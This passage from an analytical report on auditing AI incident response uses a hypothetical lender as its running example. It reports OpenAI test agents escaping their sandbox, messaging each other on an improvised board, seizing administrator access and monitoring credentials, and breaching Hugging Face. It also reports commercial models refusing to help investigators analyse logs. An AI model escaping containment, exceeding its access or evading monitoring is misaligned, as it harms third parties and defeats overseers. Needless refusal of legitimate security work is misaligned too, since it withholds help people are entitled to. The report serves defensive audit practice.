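The third premise is that tested plans make a response faster. The closest figure comes from Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Marsh, an insurance broker, compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that regularly held tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than those that did not. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes the sample as thousands of organisations.

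If 10% of companies without drills had a material event in a year, a 13% reduction would bring the share down to 8.7%. That is one fewer event a year for every 77 companies, which could easily be worth the cost of an exercise that lasts an afternoon.

But Marsh counted how often events happened, not how long they lasted or how much they cost. Companies use a response plan after an attacker has got in, so it is not obvious why having one would make events rarer. A quick response might keep some incidents too small to count as material, which would support the premise. Alternatively, companies that hold drills may also be better at installing updates and monitoring their networks, and the drills themselves might contribute little. Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh's cyber practice, leans towards a version of the second explanation, crediting planning with "secondary benefits like positive security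 behaviors and strong control implementations".

Marsh's announcement mentions neither a margin of error nor any adjustment for a company's size or its other controls. Marsh also has an interest in the result, because it sells insurance and advice on risk. Its ranking of controls also deserves little weight. Musselwhite (2025) reported in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* that response planning came fourth, but Marsh's page now puts it fifth.

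The companies also described their own drills, and a company that wants insurance has a reason to overstate them. Suppose 30% of the companies that claimed to hold drills held none, and had the same risk as those that admitted holding none. The companies that really held drills would then have had about 19% fewer events, not 13%. Overstated answers may therefore have made drills look less effective than they were.

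Marsh did not compare audited plans with unaudited ones, so its figure doesn't show whether an audit adds anything. The figure also covers cyber incidents in general, without separating out attacks on AI systems, and Ostrey can't use it to judge whether a security certificate would reduce its losses.

Researchers would need about 7,900 companies with drills and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 8.7%. A study of a few hundred companies that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence against drills. Researchers would need far fewer companies if they assigned drills at random and measured how quickly each company contained a staged attack, although a staged attack is easier to recognise than a real one.

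### How many companies have a plan for AI attacks

The share of companies with a response plan for attacks on AI is uncertain. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of executives at 1,000 organisations, conducted in February and March 2024. The results are now out of date, but the survey's design shows why a maturity score cannot replace a count of companies that have a plan.

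The survey scored each organisation from 0 to 100 on eight organisational components, including cybersecurity, and averaged the scores. An organisation with full marks on the other seven components and zero on cybersecurity would score 87.5, the threshold for the highest level of maturity. The executives surveyed were reporting on their own organisations. The survey also excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million, so it could not represent a lender of Ostrey's size.

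A more useful survey would ask whether the plan names the company's AI systems, when staff last practised it, and whether they have ever restored an earlier model.

### OpenAI's response to its own agents

The fourth premise is that auditors can tell a working plan from a paper one. A breach in July 2026 is a good test, because both of the companies that had to respond published accounts of what they did. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

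- **About 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline.
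- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 July:** A new alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day.

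The decision on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so an auditor who asked only whether a plan existed would have been satisfied. OpenAI is now adding triggers for escalation, naming the teams that must take part, and clarifying who may pause or end an activity. An auditor could probably have found these gaps earlier by following one threat through the plan, as Ostrey's auditor did with the poisoned feed.

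However, the auditor would have had to choose the right threat. The five types of attack in Ostrey's grid are all attacks on AI systems, whereas here the AI system was the attacker. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident. With such a definition, the on-call staff would not have had to decide that for themselves on a Saturday.

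The response on 5 July was much better. OpenAI preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service before resuming. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. An auditor who checked the corrective actions on 7 July would have found them done, and could not reasonably have been expected to find the new flaw.

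Monitoring the rebuilt service more closely, however, did not require knowing how the agents would attack it next. Jake Williams, one of the outside experts IANS consulted, calls the failure to monitor it more closely "nothing short of negligence". That may be harsh, since OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. But an auditor could have compared what the internal team saw in May with what those leaders knew in July. OpenAI accepts that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes this as "should have", which would be a stronger admission.

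On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. A response within two and a half hours of the alert might have prevented this. A functional exercise with a staged alert on a Sunday would have measured the response time, which could then have been compared with the two-and-a-half-hour limit.

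An audit can also miss the most important decision, however well it is done, if it covers the wrong period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the decision of 27 June.

### Hugging Face's response

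Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their severity. The agents first obtained internal data early on Saturday 11 July and took their last recorded action on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut network access.

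The agents began downloading private source code at 00:50 on Monday, about 44 hours after they first obtained internal data. A faster response that contained them at any time on Saturday or Sunday would have kept that code private.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that weekend paging had been slower. A test call at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, like the one Ostrey's auditor made, might have found a problem with reaching people, but it would not have revealed that the security systems failed to combine weak signals. To find that, Hugging Face would have needed an exercise that fed many minor signals into several systems and checked whether anyone connected them.

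Another weakness appeared during the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety measures could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Rob T. Lee, who wrote about the breach for the training company SANS and co-authored a post-mortem on it, advises companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

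The refusal would have shown up only if staff had given the model realistic attack records. An auditor who read the plan or attended a tabletop exercise would have missed it, because somebody at the exercise would have said that the team would analyse the logs with AI.

Lee also reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because investigators could not tell harmless test code from real attack tools. An auditor can check whether an organisation has such copies by restoring one.

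Hugging Face told the public about the breach on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action and before anyone had identified the attacker. Staff who think they must know the cause before notifying anyone could learn from this.

The breach is better evidence about escalation, authority and the tools responders rely on than about attacks on learned behaviour. Nobody poisoned Hugging Face's models or injected instructions into an assistant, so the case cannot show whether a lender would notice a poisoned scoring model.

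### Paperwork and false comfort

Critics can object that an audit rewards whatever an auditor can most easily see. A company could buy a template, fill in names, run an easy tabletop exercise and remove the awkward findings from its report. This work would take staff away from defences, and readers would wrongly assume that the audited company was protected.

An audit can even leave a company worse off if it gives managers false comfort. Suppose an audited plan cuts Ostrey's loss from each successful attack by 20%, but the reassured managers then raise the limit on automatic loans, which increases that loss by 30%. The loss per successful attack would be 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the original, a 4% increase.

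The usual reply is that exercises and reperformed recovery are harder to fake than documents. The Cline attack supports this. In its post-mortem, quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, Cline admits that a security researcher reported a vulnerability on 1 January 2026 and that nobody dealt with it until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable component within 30 minutes and began replacing its access tokens, the digital keys used to publish software.

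Staff deleted the wrong token. They checked their work on a management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Eight days later, the attacker used that token to release the altered version.

An auditor who inspected the same page would have seen the same empty list and marked the action as complete. Asking Cline to try the old token in a harmless way would have shown within minutes that it still worked. Finding the other weakness, the report that went unanswered for 39 days, would have required a different test, such as sending a report to the published address and seeing whether anyone replied.

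Companies can still stage a demonstration. If Ostrey knew which model the auditor would request, it could restore that one the week before and leave the rest of the archive empty. This is another reason for the auditor to choose on the day. If the archive should contain ten models but has only two, requesting one at random has an 80% chance of exposing the gap, and requesting two different models at random has a 98% chance.

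The reply is less convincing for detection and judgement. An auditor can confirm that an archive works by watching an engineer restore a model from it, but no staged alert can prove that the on-call employee will take the next ambiguous one seriously. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June was a judgement of this kind. Repeated exercises with unclear signals provide some evidence, but participants usually know when they are in one.

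The objection therefore holds for an audit that covers only documents and tabletop reports, but it is much weaker for one that also carries out a rollback, withdraws a permission and times an alert. If Ostrey can do only one day of audit work, it should spend most of that day on the rollback.

### Harms that no plan can reverse

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not restore the secrecy of the four code repositories the agents downloaded. In the formula above, this kind of harm belongs mostly to h, because the damage is complete once the attacker has a copy.

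| Harm | What a response can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Close the route and train a replacement model | The thief can keep, run and share the copy |
| Leaked payslips and bank statements | Warn applicants and replace account numbers | Strangers know the applicants' incomes and employers |
| Loans paid to a fraud ring | Stop further payments and pursue the money | Some of the money is probably gone |
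| A wrongful refusal of credit | Reconsider the application and apologise | The applicant may have lost a home or a job offer |

Stolen weights are the clearest case, because rolling back to an earlier model helps when an attacker has changed the current one but does nothing about a copy on somebody else's computer. The thief can also practise attacks on that copy with no limit on queries. If the weights were stolen from the supplier of Ostrey's assistant, the thief could remove the model's safety training as well.

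Ostrey can calculate whether a response could be fast enough. A year of applicants' documents takes up about 130 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, an attacker needs about 2.9 hours to copy them, so even if Ostrey detected the theft at once and contained it in 90 minutes, the attacker would already have about half of the documents. If Ostrey limited outgoing transfers from that archive to 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take 12 days, which would leave time for the response plan to work.

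The scoring model is much smaller. If its file is 10 megabytes, a thief could copy it out in under a second at the higher speed and in 80 seconds at the lower one. No incident commander can act that quickly, so Ostrey has to prevent the theft by restricting who and what can read the file.

An auditor can apply this to each entry in the risk register by comparing the time the harm takes to become permanent with the response times measured in exercises. If the harm would become permanent before Ostrey could respond, the auditor should not accept the response plan as the main safeguard, however well Ostrey has tested it.

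## Who audits, with what access, and what the report can claim

The auditor who watched Ostrey's rollback fail could have worked for Ostrey, a firm Ostrey hired, a certification body or a regulator. Any of these auditors could have found the gap in the archive, but they would not all have had the same access to the archive. If the rollback had worked, outsiders would have trusted some of them more than others.

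### Four kinds of auditor

An internal auditor is on Ostrey's payroll but reports to the board, not to the managers being audited. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes this role for the largest AI developers, and much of it applies to a lender. An internal auditor should be able to see anything in the company and can return every month. But a bank that finances Ostrey's loans may not want to rely on a report by someone Ostrey pays.

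Gomez and colleagues also use their judgement, rather than measurements, to estimate how quickly different findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers keep developing new methods. Findings about the systems around the model, such as logging and incident response, last longer, and those about decision-making authority last longest.

The need for scarce specialists decreases in the same order. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT audit skills to transfer well to the systems around a model, so Ostrey's internal auditor could probably repeat the rollback without machine learning expertise. Ostrey could hire specialists to run attack tests on the assistant under its own head of audit, an arrangement Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing.

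| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost to Ostrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Reports to the board, but Ostrey pays the salary | Broad and continuous | Knows the company; may need help with attack tests | A salary; repeated checks add little |
| Hired external auditor | Works outside Ostrey, but Ostrey chooses and pays the firm | Whatever the contract allows | Ostrey can choose a firm with the right specialists | A fee for each audit, plus staff time |
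| Certification body | Works outside Ostrey, for a fee, usually under an accreditation body's supervision | Enough to check one published standard | Management systems more than attacks | A fee for the certificate and for regular return visits |
| Regulator | Ostrey neither chooses nor can dismiss it | Legal powers to demand evidence | Varies, and many companies compete for its experts' time | Staff time, and a possible penalty |

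Regulators are independent, but a lender like Ostrey cannot order an inspection to reassure its bank. Regulators do have the strongest claim to access. The authorities that enforce the AI Act can examine a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if the other evidence proves insufficient. Gekker and colleagues argue that government-run attack tests can be better than commercial ones, because governments can use intelligence about real attackers. But they are discussing the largest AI developers, and a consumer lender is unlikely to get such a test.

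Ostrey would probably do best with both internal and external auditors. Its internal auditor could repeat the rollback after each retraining, and once a year an external auditor could pick a date, watch one rollback and check the records of the others.

### When a provider can assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes into service, the AI Act requires its provider to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets providers do this themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness. Ostrey would check its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. It could declare that its scoring model meets Article 15(5) without any outsider examining the model.

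The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. Providers of those systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to make such assessments. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

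The delay to prEN 18282 could therefore force a maker of face recognition systems to hire an assessor. It does not change who assesses Ostrey's model, but it means Ostrey has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and then judge whether it has complied.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes it planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so Ostrey should describe its quarterly retraining in that assessment. An auditor should treat the signed declaration as a claim and ask for the evidence behind it, starting with the security tests.

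### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to govern its use of AI. A certificate shows that a certification body found such a system in place, not that any particular model withstands an attack. An assessor could confirm that Ostrey had identified data poisoning as a risk and reviewed its plan every year without ever asking an engineer to restore a model.

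ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as the competence of their assessors. It might give Ostrey more confidence in whoever issues its certificate, but Ostrey cannot be certified against it.

Compact points out that neither standard covers the assurance of an individual AI system, and concludes that the standards cannot provide the assurance the AI Act requires. "Assurance" is too strong a word when a lender may assess itself, but Ostrey would still have to assess the scoring model even if its management system were certified.

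SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and results.

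Ostrey is most likely to receive one from the assistant's supplier. A Type 2 report would be good evidence about who can log in to the supplier's servers and how its staff handle incidents. But the supplier writes the description of its own system and selects the controls meant to satisfy the criteria, so the report may never mention prompt injection. Ostrey should check that the description includes the model service it buys. It should also read the list of controls the supplier expects customers to operate, because the supplier's accountant will not have tested those at Ostrey.

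Gomez and colleagues observe that leading AI developers already obtain ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and outside evaluations of particular model capabilities, but find little evidence that anyone checks the governance of the whole company or whether it follows its own safety framework. Ostrey could receive several favourable documents from its supplier and still not know who at the supplier would tell customers about a poisoned model.

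### Writing suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. It does not require a published standard for the subject, so Ostrey and its auditor may write their own criteria, provided these are *suitable*, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

Suppose Ostrey proposes the criterion "The company can recover from data poisoning." It is relevant and easy to understand. But it isn't reliable in ISAE 3000's sense, because two competent auditors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a recovery that took a month meets it. It is also incomplete, because it leaves out how long Ostrey might take to discover an attack, which Ostrey's bank would want to know.

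The four-hour target for a restoration test would be a better criterion, provided it applied to any date the auditor picked from the past year. If Ostrey asked to shorten the year to 13 weeks, the auditor should find out why. The shorter limit could be neutral if it reflected how quickly Ostrey usually notices bad loans, but not if Ostrey chose it because its archive goes back no further.

The auditor must also make the criteria available to the report's readers, because a bank that has never seen them cannot tell what "Ostrey met the agreed criteria" means.

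The claim "The assistant resists prompt injection" is harder to turn into a suitable criterion. A written test plan with a threat model, a budget and a pass mark may be enough, but the auditor can then conclude only that the assistant passed that test. If the auditor and Ostrey cannot agree on suitable criteria, ISAE 3000 does not allow the auditor to give an assurance conclusion on the claim.

The auditor could still do useful work under a different standard, ISRS 4400, which covers *agreed-upon procedures*. The auditor carries out a list of steps and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. For example, the auditor might write, "We submitted 300 documents with injected instructions, and none led the assistant to mark a false income as verified." This format seems more honest for most attack tests because it lets the reader decide what the number means.

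### Limited assurance, reasonable assurance and qualified conclusions

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, Ostrey met the criteria." For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Ostrey did not meet the criteria." The standard does not attach a percentage to either level.

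In October, an auditor working towards limited assurance might have read step 9 of Ostrey's plan, asked the lead engineer about it and stopped there. The engineer believed step 9 would work, so the report could truthfully have said that nothing had come to the auditor's attention.

Compact advises auditors to tell readers which procedures support reasonable assurance and which support only limited assurance, and puts tests of controls in the second group. This division is too simple, because ISAE 3000 applies the level of assurance to the conclusion, which rests on all the evidence together. Watching engineers attempt a rollback is a test of a control, and it produced the most important finding in Ostrey's file. Readers would learn more from a list of what the auditor did for each finding.

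An auditor who finds a problem or cannot get enough evidence can modify the conclusion in three ways. In a *qualified* conclusion, the auditor states that Ostrey met the criteria "except for" a specific problem. In an *adverse* conclusion, the auditor states that Ostrey did not meet the criteria because the problem is too widespread to be treated as an exception. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor gives no conclusion because too much of the necessary evidence was unavailable.

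Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified conclusion. Suppose Ostrey asks for a conclusion on model poisoning in both systems, but the assistant's supplier refuses to show anyone how it trained the model. The auditor would have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. If Ostrey had instead left the supplier's model out of the contract, the auditor could give a clean conclusion on what remained. The report should then state the exclusion next to the conclusion. Otherwise, Ostrey could get a clean report by excluding whatever it expected to fail. If Ostrey uses an alternative measure, as the draft European standard permits, the report should also name both the measure and the technique it replaces.

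### Professional judgement and comparable results

Compact argues that unclear standards should not stop auditors from examining AI systems, and that they can rely on general IT audit experience, professional judgement and even creativity. Lenders already use these systems to make decisions about people, and if every auditor waited for a perfect standard, nobody independent would examine the systems. The article presents an audit approach from KPMG, an accounting firm that would benefit from more such work, but the argument does not depend on the firm's interest.

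The objection is that self-chosen criteria make audits impossible to compare. On its October results, Ostrey would have passed an audit with the criterion "Engineers can restore the previous model within four hours", because they did it in 50 minutes, but failed one that required a clean model from any date in the past year. Both criteria are defensible. A bank that saw "passed" on Ostrey's report and "failed" on a competitor's could easily lend to the company with the worse archive.

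The bank would be better informed if each report gave the measurement as well as the verdict. If Ostrey can recover from poisoning discovered within 13 weeks, and its competitor from poisoning discovered within 40, the bank can compare the two whatever pass mark each auditor used. This works because two competent auditors who examined the same archive would measure roughly the same number of weeks. Attack success rates can't be compared this way because they depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. Compact's case for going ahead is therefore strong for response plans and much weaker for claims that a system resists attack.

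Gekker and colleagues complain more broadly that standards for AI security have multiplied, but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. Reliable testing tools do not exist for many attacks specific to AI. They add that companies cannot reliably assess the security of the AI suppliers they depend on. Ostrey is in this position with its assistant.

This finding has weaker support than the number of experts suggests. After a round of interviews, 14 workshop participants scored the importance of each task, and seven more experts judged how difficult it would be. Those scores produced the rankings. Individual authors then wrote the analysis of each task from their own knowledge and research, so the statement that verification methods are lacking is the opinion of specialists, not a result of the scoring. In the rankings, auditing protocols came seventh for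 importance but were not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

The authors' commercial interests also matter here. Three of the 12 work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits to AI developers, and two of them co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The finding is still plausible, because neither the AI Act nor ETSI's baseline sets a pass mark for auditors to apply.

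### Four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels are a January 2026 scale for auditing the most advanced AI developers. Each level specifies how long the audit lasts, how much access the auditor has, and what the auditor could still miss.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it assumes or can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | The company's statements are largely true |
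| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; logs, incident records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Those areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
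| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; inspections at short notice; tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

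Ostrey's October audit does not fit any one level. It was short, like a level 1 audit, but it uncovered a gap between the written plan and what engineers could do, which is not expected below level 2. Ostrey is small enough for an auditor to test the whole archive in an afternoon. The auditor had less than level 1 access to the assistant, because the supplier offered one version of the model and no internal documents. A single level on the cover would therefore understate what the audit established about the scoring model and overstate what it established about the assistant.

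Auditors of ordinary companies can still use the last column of the table. If a report states "We assumed that the areas we sampled were representative", readers can challenge that assumption.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to undergo independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so and says the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York already required a single audit when a developer first qualified, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois requirement in New York.

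| Measure | Who is subject to it | What it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A yearly audit of compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state register and standards for auditors | In law since 9 September 2026; start date unconfirmed |
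| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, voluntarily | Internal controls, an internal check, an external audit and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal deadline |

Under the Illinois Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

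The Act is much less specific about criteria. Auditors must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the rules, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. That framework must cover subjects such as the security of unreleased models and the response to serious incidents, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A vague framework would therefore be easier to comply with than an exact one.

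CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators the audits would require "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms are capable of the work. He may well be right, but those firms could still disagree about what counts as substantial compliance.

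California's AB 1405, which addresses who may call themselves an AI auditor, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Richard Ramos, a journalist, reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors, and that a companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law. An analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 for the California State Assembly defines a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires. If the final text kept that definition, AB 1405 does not itself require any company to be audited.

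The White House accord follows a pattern familiar from other industries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The audited companies will therefore help write the criteria, so outside readers have reason to ask how neutral those criteria are.

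The Illinois Act lets developers comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require an equivalent independent audit. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

None of these measures requires an audit of Ostrey. Its supplier may fall under the Illinois Act, and if so, Ostrey could read the published summary from 2028 onwards. Ostrey would find little in it about doctored bank statements, because the Act mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

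### Two conclusions for Ostrey

Ostrey's bank asks for the result of the October audit. Suppose Ostrey also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its marketing department suggests this wording:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that Ostrey Credit's AI systems are protected against data poisoning, prompt injection and other attacks. Ostrey has a tested response plan, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and complies with the EU AI Act.

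Parts of this statement are literally true. Ostrey holds the certificate, and it has a tested plan if a tabletop exercise counts as a test. But nobody tested whether either system resists attacks, and there is no criterion for "protected". The auditor did not examine compliance with the AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not yet apply to Ostrey. The statement is also undated, so a reader in 2028 could take it as current.

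Compact advises auditors to report whether a system met the criteria at the time of the assessment, and to avoid any suggestion of certainty about the future. The evidence in Ostrey's file would support this:

> We examined whether, in the 12 months to 31 October 2026, Ostrey Credit had a response plan for attacks on its scoring model and its document assistant, had tested the plan and had put it into operation. Our criteria were the requirements on incident management and recovery in ETSI EN 304 223, plus two of its recommendations, on restoring a known good state and analysing logs for anomalies, which Ostrey agreed beforehand to treat as requirements. The annex contains the full criteria and the procedures behind each finding. Our qualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, is that Ostrey met these criteria in all material respects, with five exceptions. First, Ostrey could not restore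 a clean scoring model when we assumed that poisoning had begun 30 weeks earlier. It can reliably do so only if it discovers the poisoning within 13 weeks of first training on the affected records. Second, Ostrey held a tabletop exercise in March but no functional exercise, and had not tested a restoration before our audit. Third, the assistant continued to verify incomes on queued applications for 30 minutes after an administrator withdrew its power to do so. Fourth, analysts reviewed six of 1,400 filter alerts late, all from one weekend in August. Fifth, Ostrey's supplier has no contractual duty to announce model updates, although Ostrey had recorded this problem as resolved. We did not test whether either system resists attacks or examine how the supplier trained the assistant's model, and we give no conclusion on these matters or any period after 31 October 2026.

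Another auditor might consider "except for" too lenient. Recovery is one of the main purposes of a response plan, and it failed completely for poisoning that Ostrey discovers late, which could justify an adverse conclusion. But the alert and the night call worked, new applications stopped at once when the administrator withdrew the permission, and engineers could restore the previous model, which all support the qualified conclusion. The bank does not have to settle this, because it can see the 13-week limit in the first exception and ask Ostrey how long it usually takes to notice that a group of loans has gone bad.
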